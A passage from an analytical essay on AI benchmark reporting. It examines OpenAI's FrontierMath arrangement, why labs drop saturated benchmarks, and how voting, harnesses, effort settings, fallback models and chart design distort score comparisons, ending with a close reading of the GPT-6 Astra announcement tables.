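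The public learned about OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath in stages. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch set out the ownership and access terms in January 2025, after criticism on the forum LessWrong.

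The critical post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that the institute had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, without naming it.

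Several commenters thought that a promise not to train on the problems didn't address the larger advantage of having them. A lab with the questions and answers can test dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Other labs couldn't do this with FrontierMath. OpenAI denied using the data to guide o3's development at all, and the launch came soon after the problems were created. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which was still unfinished.

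OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own result of about 10% on 18 April. On a set of 200 problems, the difference between 25% and 10% is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computation, and noted that its own test used an updated set of problems. Dataconomy reports that the public version of o3 was tuned for chat and products and ran with less computation than the one OpenAI tested in December.

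OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so the 25% was probably a true result for a system that customers couldn't buy. The score is weak evidence of cheating, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well on Epoch's test too, at least on the problems that hadn't changed.

The secrecy is harder to defend. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, and they call such behaviour a threat to the very idea of AI evaluation. That seems too strong, since Epoch remained free to publish an unflattering score and did so four months later. But people who saw the 25% score in December didn't know about the access, so they couldn't take it into account.

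FrontierMath is still prominent in OpenAI's announcements. Astra's opening paragraphs include a 98% score on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems.

### Dropping a benchmark that has become too easy

The most common innocent explanation for a missing benchmark is saturation, which means that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that most recent benchmarks reach this point within one to two years. A lab that kept reporting every old benchmark would fill its tables with near-identical scores.

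Much of the evidence is consistent with labs dropping benchmarks on which their models have little left to gain. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks labs reported in 2025 were at most three years old. MMLU was the most popular benchmark among fully open-source models but only 35th among closed ones, which were generally stronger and had less left to gain on it. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain found no MMLU score for any of the four leading models they examined. But they caution that a lab may also drop a test because of its cost or because of how the result would look.

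OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how the two explanations can overlap. Chan noticed that the announcement covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier, and a different selection from the one in OpenAI's own GPT-4 launch. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four (GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard). Opus had already scored at least 95% on the first three, so saturation is a good enough reason to leave them out. But it had scored 86.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, the same as on MMLU, which OpenAI kept. Saturation therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI left out BIG-Bench Hard, and Chan's suspicion remains possible for that benchmark.

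Labs also abandon tests because the questions or the grading are bad. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system found major flaws, such as wrong answer keys or missing instructions, in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. These rates may be somewhat high, because on one benchmark 58% of the system's findings closely matched repairs that the maintainers had proposed independently, although the maintainers had probably missed some flaws too. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, the benchmark is saturated at around 90%.

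OpenAI cited unreliable grading as a reason it stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified internally. But labs don't consistently drop benchmarks for this reason. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 announcements came after this report.

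Other labs' announcements can help show whether a lab dropped a test because it was saturated or to hide a loss. If the test was saturated, the leading labs should all drop it at about the same time, including the one with the highest score, and replace it with a harder test of the same skill. If the lab was hiding a loss, models' scores on the test should still differ widely, and the lab in front should keep reporting it. The lab that dropped the test may replace it with one that measures something else or one it created itself.

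*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for such traces across many models at once. It puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale of ability and finds no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting. This makes widespread hiding less likely, but a test of that kind could easily miss a few concealed losses.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows why selective reporting is hard to measure statistically. It applies a method for data with non-random gaps to benchmark results in research papers. One equation predicts the score, another predicts whether anyone reports it, and the method estimates the correlation between what the two leave unexplained. A positive correlation would suggest that researchers publish better-than-expected scores more often. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate reached its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the method had failed.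 Other estimates contradicted each other, with 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation.

To get a reliable estimate, researchers need a factor that affects whether an announcement reports a score but not how good the score is. The paper suggests using benchmark release dates. A benchmark released the day before a launch will be missing from the announcement no matter how well the model would have done on it.

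The simplest way to check a single missing benchmark is for an outsider to run it. Such checks are still uncommon. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that few results come from more than one source, and that when they do, the sources often disagree. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI left out of the Astra tables, would be a good candidate. Saturation isn't an obvious reason for the omission, because Fable 5's score of 80.3% seems to leave room for improvement, unless many of the remaining tasks are faulty. OpenAI doesn't leave out every loss, since it included Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 57.2% to 65.0%. An independent score for Astra on SWE-Bench Pro would show whether it trails there too.

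## Are the models in one table tested under the same conditions?

Often they aren't, because labs copy many of their rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements, and each lab tests in its own way. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported that the model scored 90.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4, and was the first to beat human experts on the test. But Gemini Ultra worked through each question up to 32 times, while GPT-4 answered each one once.

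Google's technical report also gave scores for both models under the same conditions. With the 32-attempt method, GPT-4 rose to 87.3% and Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 points. With a single answer per question, Gemini Ultra fell to 83.7% and trailed by 2.7 points. Google's headline comparison used Gemini Ultra's 32-attempt score and GPT-4's single-answer score.

### Prompts and votes

Step-by-step (or chain-of-thought) prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It usually raises scores on problems with several steps, because the model can build on what it has already written. OpenAI used it for GPT-4o in May 2024 and reported 88.7% on MMLU. The other models in the comparison were tested without it, and Chan found that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under their conditions. That cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4, about the size of the standard error. OpenAI's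 caption mentioned the prompting method but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

A lab can also put worked examples (sample questions with correct answers) in the prompt to show the model what form of answer the grader expects. Chan notes that the number of examples often differs between models in the same report, and the wording of the prompts almost always does. These differences probably matter less for current models, which reason at length without a special prompt.

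Another method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and its attempts are independent of each other:

| Votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 25 | 84.6% |

With five votes, at least three must be right, and the chance of that is 10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683. The model is the same in all three rows, but the lab pays for 25 answers instead of one. Voting can also hurt a model that is right only 40% of the time, since 25 votes lower its accuracy to 15.4%. Voting tends to work well on tests like AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, because wrong answers are scattered over many numbers and the right one can win with much less than half of the votes.

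Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt then has a 99% chance of solving the task within five. This rule is reasonable for a programmer who can run every attempt through automatic checks, but someone asking a medical question can't tell which of the five answers is right.

xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 started an argument about voting. In its chart of AIME 2025 scores, xAI extended the Grok 3 bars in a lighter shade, up to the score the models reached by majority vote over 64 answers. OpenAI's o3-mini had only its single-answer score. Grok 3 was behind o3-mini at high effort on single answers and ahead of it with the votes. OpenAI employees objected, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. It had, but those charts compared OpenAI's models with each other.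 The shading at least let a careful reader find the single-answer scores.

### Effort, tools and harness

The leaderboards that the data company Snorkel AI publishes alongside its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* list Claude Opus 5 twice on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored 44.3% at maximum effort and 36.9% at high effort. These two settings of the same model differ by 7.4 points, a gap that would look like a clear win in a table of rival models.

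Tools matter because a model that can run code doesn't have to do long arithmetic in text, and one with web search can look up facts it would otherwise have to recall. So labs usually label Humanity's Last Exam scores "with tools" or "without tools", and comparing one kind with the other is a mistake.

The same model can also do much better in one harness than in another. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modeling tasks, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.9% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Astra either doubles Fable's score or ties it, depending on which OpenAI product is counted. These percentages amount to 16 tasks and 8, so chance may explain part of the difference. The gap can be even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra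 in different harnesses.

In other cases the harness hardly matters. MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam in both Codex and Claude Code. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 5.2-point spread among three coding agents running the same model on SWE-bench Verified. Readers can't predict from a benchmark's name how much the harness will matter, so they need to know which one was used for every column.

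When someone else's test doesn't reproduce a lab's score, the harness is one of the first things to check. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter concludes that OpenAI gamed the benchmark, although he grants that its changes could perhaps be justified. "Gamed" seems too strong if OpenAI only picked the harness that suited o1 best, but he is right that the score then can't be compared with those of models run in a different harness.

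Time limits affect slow models most. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 took about 87 minutes per task (177 hours in total) and GPT-6 Astra took about 39 (80 hours in total). A limit of one hour per task would probably cut off many more of Opus's attempts than Astra's. Google DeepMind tested one of its own models on the same tasks with a five-hour limit and reported 75.8%. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, Google DeepMind also used its own harness and left its safety filters on.

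### Tasks left out of the score

Sometimes a lab can't run part of a benchmark. For a long time, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 didn't work on its infrastructure. In the GPT-4.1 announcement of April 2025, OpenAI said the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

The omission mattered more in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the 477 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on all 500. GPT-5 would have scored between 71.5% and 76.1% on the full set, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved, so nobody could tell from the published numbers which model was ahead. OpenAI had a technical reason for leaving the tasks out and disclosed it.

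Changing a benchmark's tasks can reverse the order of two models. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 63.2% to 59.3% on the 147 public tasks in the older version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, but Astra leads 73.1% to 71.6% on the 122 tasks in version 1.1. Each model ran in its own company's harness both times.

These figures give partial credit for unfinished tasks. By pass rate, which counts only fully completed tasks, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on version 1.1 as well, at 43.4% to 42.6%. A lab could show either model ahead by choosing which correct figure to report.

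### When a second model answers

Fallback models make it harder to tell which model produced a score. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology and blocked flagged prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code noted the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. API users got a refusal unless they turned the fallback on.

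Testers scored the fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis counted them toward Fable 5's score on its index, where they were used for about 8% of tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when fallback answers counted, but 94th with 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

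Such large drops occur only on subjects that the filters cover. Across all of Vals AI's index, Fable 5 lost just 0.22 points.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has enough detail to work out a third option. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback model took over in 23 of 267 tasks:

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Fable 5.1's score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's answers | 85.0% | The service with the fallback switched on |
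| Count them as failures | 79.0% | Fable 5.1 alone, with its filters |
| Leave them out | 86.5% | Fable 5.1 on the tasks its filters allow |

Leaving out the tasks that went to fallback models gives the highest score because those models solved 16 of 23, a lower rate than Fable 5.1 achieved on the tasks it handled itself. A reader who sees only "86.5%" wouldn't know that a user might get a weaker model, or no answer, on nearly a tenth of the tasks.

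### The GPT-6.2 Astra launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed that the model had scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. The benchmark consists of long professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or analysing cancer survival data. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model.

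*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 极客公园 (GeekPark), gives the scores as 78.3% for Astra and 72.8% for Fable 5.2. It treats the exclusion of the nine tasks as OpenAI's own decision and as an example of selective scoring hidden in small print. But Newsroom America and 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026) describe the nine tasks as missing from the leaderboard result. OpenAI therefore probably reused a score from which the benchmark's maintainers had already removed those tasks. The maintainers had also separated out fallback tasks when they tested Fable 5 in June.

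A calculation shows whom the exclusion helps. If 72.8% is Fable 5.2's average on the other 113 tasks, its score on all 122 depends on what the fallback model achieved on the nine:

| Fallback's average on the nine tasks | Fable 5.2 on all 122 tasks | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.8% | 3.5 points |
| 71.6% (Opus 5.5's average on the benchmark) | 72.7% | 5.6 points |
| 0% | 67.4% | 10.9 points |

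Astra stays ahead in every case. Removing the same nine tasks from Astra's score would also leave it ahead of Fable, with at least 76.6% even if it had earned full marks on all nine.

The exclusion lowers Fable 5.2's score only if the fallback model did better on the nine tasks than Fable did on the rest. In June the fallback model did worse, passing 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it, while Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The combined rate was 22.0%. The November exclusion therefore probably raised Fable 5.2's score slightly or barely changed it, and OpenAI was right to mention the exclusion.

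GeekPark's criticism is stronger on Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's chart for this benchmark shows Google's model scoring 77.4% at $4.60 per task, compared with $4.47 for Astra, but GeekPark reports that OpenAI's text doesn't mention Gemini. The 77.4% matches Snorkel AI's leaderboard, where Gemini ranked first before Astra came out.

Astra leads Gemini by 0.9 points, but the size of the lead depends on the effort level. Astra scored 78.3% at its second-highest setting, XHigh, but 77.6% at maximum effort. With 122 tasks, the standard error of the gap could be as large as 5 points, though partial credit and testing both models on the same tasks make it smaller. The two models are practically tied in score and cost. Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable is also uncertain for the same reason.

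The text compares Astra with Fable, which scores well below it and costs twenty times as much, although the chart also includes Gemini, which is level with Astra on both score and cost. Choosing Fable favours OpenAI far more than the nine tasks could. Newsroom America and 凤凰网 both repeated the comparison with Fable without mentioning Gemini, and 凤凰网 put the 5% cost figure in its headline.

OpenAI's cost figure is also somewhat flattering. GeekPark reports that on the Artificial Analysis index, Astra cost $4 per task and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54. Astra therefore cost 15% as much as Fable, which is still a big saving but three times the share OpenAI claimed.

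### Single models, services and special versions

Fable with a fallback is a service made up of two models, and people disagree about whether it belongs in a table of single models. Those who would include it argue that customers buy the service. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the filters describes a version the public can't use. A score with the filters also has a weakness, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

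A researcher who wants to know what one model can do learns little from the score of a service that uses several. If the service sends hard questions to a stronger model, its score may come mostly from a model that the column heading doesn't name.

The same question came up with ChatGPT in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a system with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Most of the headline scores came from the reasoning model, so a user whose question went to the fast one got a weaker model under the same name. The router broke down on the first day, and Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A fair table entry for such a service would give a score for the whole system, including the router, and the share of questions each model answered.

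A lab can enter a different model for each benchmark and report the scores it would get from a router that always picked the best model. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". No single model that customers could download matched all the reported scores.

In April 2025 Meta also advertised Llama 4 Maverick's second place on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. The model that earned it was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned to please human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. When the site tested the version that people could actually download, it came in around 32nd. Meta had disclosed the experimental version in its announcement, but few readers would have guessed how much the difference mattered. (Labs also test many variants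 on LMArena privately before they choose one to publish.)

A model can also change after its launch, which can make its earlier scores inaccurate. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 and later released it again under the same name with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two versions on APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark. On the half of the benchmark that involves finding faults from a running system's records, the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half, which involves building and connecting software, it fell by only 2 points. The score on APEX-Agents, a separate test of office work, barely changed. The new version still ranked first on APEX-SWE.

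### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead even when the scores behind it are comparable. During the GPT-5 launch livestream, OpenAI showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores where the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning (52.8%) was taller than the bar for o3 (69.1%). GPT-4o's bar (30.8%) was as tall as o3's. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and the charts in the written announcement were correct. The error was probably an accident, since viewers could spot it within minutes from the numbers printed above the bars, but it made the new model look better than the old one.

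Cutting off the bottom of the axis is more common and harder to notice. The Claude Opus 4.5 chart that TechTalks criticised showed that model at 80.9% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9%. The first bar would be 4% taller than the second on an axis that starts at zero, and 38% taller on one that starts at 70. A cut axis can be useful when small differences matter, such as between 98% and 99% reliability, but the chart then needs error bars too. Without them, readers will see a gap of one standard error as a large lead.

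### Testing each model at its best

Labs can defend unequal conditions by arguing that each model should be tested at its best. Identical conditions can favor some models over others. Chan gives the example of Google's PaLM, which often did worse with step-by-step prompting, while most other models did better. Either requiring or banning the technique for every model would have put some at a disadvantage. Harnesses raise the same problem because labs train their models to work with their own tools. Claude's score in OpenAI's Codex may reflect the mismatch between model and harness more than Claude's ability.

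The argument holds only if the lab works equally hard to get the best score from every model. Usually it knows its own model far better and has months to find the right prompts and settings, while a rival's model may get a single run at the default settings. On MMLU, OpenAI compared GPT-4o at its best with models that hadn't received the same attention. OpenAI did better in the GPT-6 Astra tables, where it reported the maximum score at any effort level. But a maximum over five settings will be somewhat higher than a maximum over two by chance alone, so the number of settings should be the same for each model.

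The right test conditions also depend on what the reader wants to know. A safety researcher who asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs the best result achieved with any harness and any budget, because a determined attacker would look for the most effective setup. A customer needs scores from settings that are on sale, along with what each one costs.

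## What does a close reading of one announcement show?

The 40 rows of scores and 17 numbered footnotes in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement make Astra look less dominant than the opening paragraphs do. OpenAI changed several scores after the launch on 3 September 2026. Unless otherwise dated, the figures below come from the English page as it stood on 5 September.

### The headline and the scores

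Astra came fourth out of six models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the broadest test in OpenAI's tables, although OpenAI's headline claim is that Astra is the world's most intelligent model. It scored 61.2, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1), and only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra's 57.2% was the lowest of the four scores and Fable 5.1's 65.0% was the highest.

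Astra does much better in most of the other rows. Of the 27 rows with a score for at least one rival, it leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. That is a strong record, even considering that OpenAI chose the rows.

The other three losses are narrow, but all are in coding, and OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads in only three of the six coding rows: an internal benchmark, DeepSWE (by 0.3 points) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (by 2.1 points over Fable 5.1). The Terminal-Bench lead seems real, because Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the benchmark itself and got 59% for Astra and 52% for Fable 5.1.

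The headline became easier to defend soon after the launch. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 of its index with version 4.2, which has harder tasks and more private test sets. In results dated 9 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, with Sol six points lower. Astra had moved from fourth place to joint first in about a week. It cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. But OpenAI didn't have those results when it wrote the headline, and a tie doesn't make Astra the most intelligent model.

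OpenAI's opening sentence also calls Astra the most aligned model. Only one alignment row includes rivals, and it reports an internal test of misbehaviour during computer use. Astra scored 2.4% (lower is better), compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5, 18.3% for Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol. OpenAI ran every model in the same generic harness, without the extra protections its own products add, so the conditions match better here than in most of the table. However, it chose tasks "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior" and doesn't say which model it selected them against. If it kept tasks on which Sol had misbehaved, Sol would look worse than it should relative to the other models.

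### Ninety-one blank cells

The table has five comparison columns, so there are 200 cells for other models' scores. Ninety-one are blank:

| Comparison model | Blank cells out of 40 | Reason: refusals | Reason: different settings | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
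| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 91 | 6 | 1 | 84 |

The six refusals are the two Fable models on three life-science benchmarks, where OpenAI reports that they refused most of the questions. The seventh reason is only implied. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used Claude scores from the official settings, while Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. (This may also be why Fable 5 has no score there.)

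Many of the other blanks probably have innocent causes. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, the day before Astra. Two alignment rows test how models behave with Auto-review, a safeguard in OpenAI's Codex. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that Fable 5 had no published result on ARC-AGI-3. In six rows, Fable 5 has a score but Fable 5.1 doesn't, as one would expect if nobody had tested the newer version yet.

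One of those six blank cells is in the row for the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which Fable 5.1 would have won. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 led the index with 70, three points above Astra. OpenAI may not have had that score on launch day. The cell was still blank on OpenAI's Japanese page a week later, but by then Artificial Analysis had published new results in which the two models tied at 62.

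Sol's missing score on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain, since OpenAI can test its own model whenever it likes. Astra is also furthest behind a rival on this benchmark, and without Sol's score readers can't tell whether Astra is better or worse than its predecessor.

OpenAI printed the scores of all three Claude models in the two rows where Astra does worst, so the blanks don't look like an attempt to hide losses. The bigger problem is that a dash can mean either a refusal or a test that nobody ran, and a reader can't tell which.

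### The missing column

The table leaves out Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which came out on 2 September. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out the same day and is included, so lack of time can't fully explain the omission.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists a score of 75.4% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Astra scored 74.1%, the highest figure in OpenAI's row. Meta also reports 98.1% on the longer version of MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a very long text. Astra scored 96.3%, and OpenAI's row includes no rivals. The two labs' MRCR figures are probably comparable, because Meta gives Sol the same scores as OpenAI does on both versions. If OpenAI had included Muse Spark, Astra would have lost first place in both rows.

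OpenAI had a fair reason to leave out those two scores. Both come from Muse Spark's "max" reasoning mode, which customers couldn't use because Meta was still holding it back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Meta had also run the DeepSWE test itself, although it used the same harness as the benchmark's public leaderboard. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) found no entry for the model on that leaderboard on 4 September.

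OpenAI also couldn't have copied Meta's whole column. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Meta reports 46.7% for Sol and OpenAI reports 18.1%, while Artificial Analysis got 60% with its own implementation. The labs evidently ran different versions of the test, so Muse Spark's 49.6% doesn't show that it beat Astra, which scored 41.4%.

TechRepublic reports that the mode available to customers scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, practically the same as Astra. OpenAI could have included that score with a label. Leaving it out probably didn't hide a better coding model, because Muse Spark scored 54 on the Coding Agent Index in the 9 September results, eight points below Astra.

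### Is 74.1% against 73.8% a lead?

Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 percentage points on DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 tasks, and each model is run on the full set four times. For a single run at Astra's score of 74.1%, the standard error of a proportion is √(0.741 × 0.259/113), or 4.1 percentage points.

Four runs reduce that error, but not as much as four times the number of tasks would, because the runs repeat the same 113 tasks. Repeating them averages out the model's luck on each task, but not the luck of which tasks were chosen. If all 452 attempts were independent, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points, so the true figure is somewhere between 2.1 and 4.1.

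A difference of 0.3 points is about one more successful attempt out of 452, so it isn't a lead. Sol (72.7%) and Opus 5 (73.7%) are just as hard to separate from Astra. When Artificial Analysis ran DeepSWE in Codex, Sol beat Astra 72% to 68%, but that gap is also small enough to be chance. According to Tenten, the benchmark's leaderboard publishes an uncertainty range for each score, but OpenAI's table doesn't include any.

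The effort levels differ too. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists Astra's 74.1% at "Extra High" and Gemini's 73.8% at "High". This is consistent with OpenAI's stated rule of reporting each model's maximum.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The most striking row in the table is ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 99.9%, Opus 5 30.2% and Sol 7.8%, but Astra's score comes from a different harness.

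In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning between moves and replaced old messages with a summary, a method called compaction.

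ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested Astra both ways. It calls its own harness "Standard" and the one with the provider's features "Provider Adapter":

| Harness and tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, official score | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, official score | – | – | 99.9% |
| Standard, public tasks | 13.3% | – | – |
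| OpenAI's harness with the two changed settings, public tasks | 38.3% | – | – |

ARC Prize's page on Astra has no Provider Adapter score for Sol. The closest substitute is the 38.3% from OpenAI's July test, but that test used the public tasks, which seem to be easier. If the two settings raised Sol's official score by the same factor as in that test, it would be about 22%. This rough estimate suggests that Astra's score is four or five times Sol's, whereas in OpenAI's table it is almost 13 times as high. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's score is eight times Sol's.

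Any of these comparisons shows a huge improvement. But OpenAI had argued five weeks earlier that the official harness made Sol look much worse than it was. It then used the official score for Sol and its own harness for Astra. The footnote mentions Astra's two changed settings without naming them, and it omits the Standard score and the harness used for the other two models. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat.

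Choosing the Provider Adapter is defensible in itself. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any API customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is fine if the lab clearly reports the settings and the cost. OpenAI's harness is one he would accept, but the company's announcement doesn't include the cost.

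Reporting the cost would have helped OpenAI. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the 99.9% run and $26,098 on the 62.7% run. The higher-scoring run cost less because the model kept its earlier reasoning and didn't have to repeat it. The harness affected the score more than the effort level did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

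It is also unclear how far Astra is ahead of Opus 5 when each model has a harness that suits it. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Opus 5 may still have scored below 100%, because ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need. Nvidia's harness may also be the kind that Chollet rejects.

The gap between harnesses persisted in the next version. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Only the standard harness can still show improvement in OpenAI's models.

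### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then took it down for a reason it said it couldn't disclose. When the post came back, some of the numbers were different. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. These are some of the changes she found, with the figures from 5 September added:

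| Score | First version | Later on launch day | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

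Within two days, all five scores were back to their original values, so OpenAI gained no lasting advantage from these edits. Some changes also helped its rivals. On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%, and both increases remained.

A difference of almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 may amount to only four problems. The Tier 4 scores all match a whole number of problems out of 41, allowing for rounding. If the set has 41 problems, Astra solved 40, and Fable 5.1's published score went from 36 correct answers to 32 and back to 36. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore four problems, the same as the difference between Fable 5.1's two published scores. OpenAI's Japanese page lists Fable 5 at 90.2%, which would be one problem more than the 87.8% on the English page.

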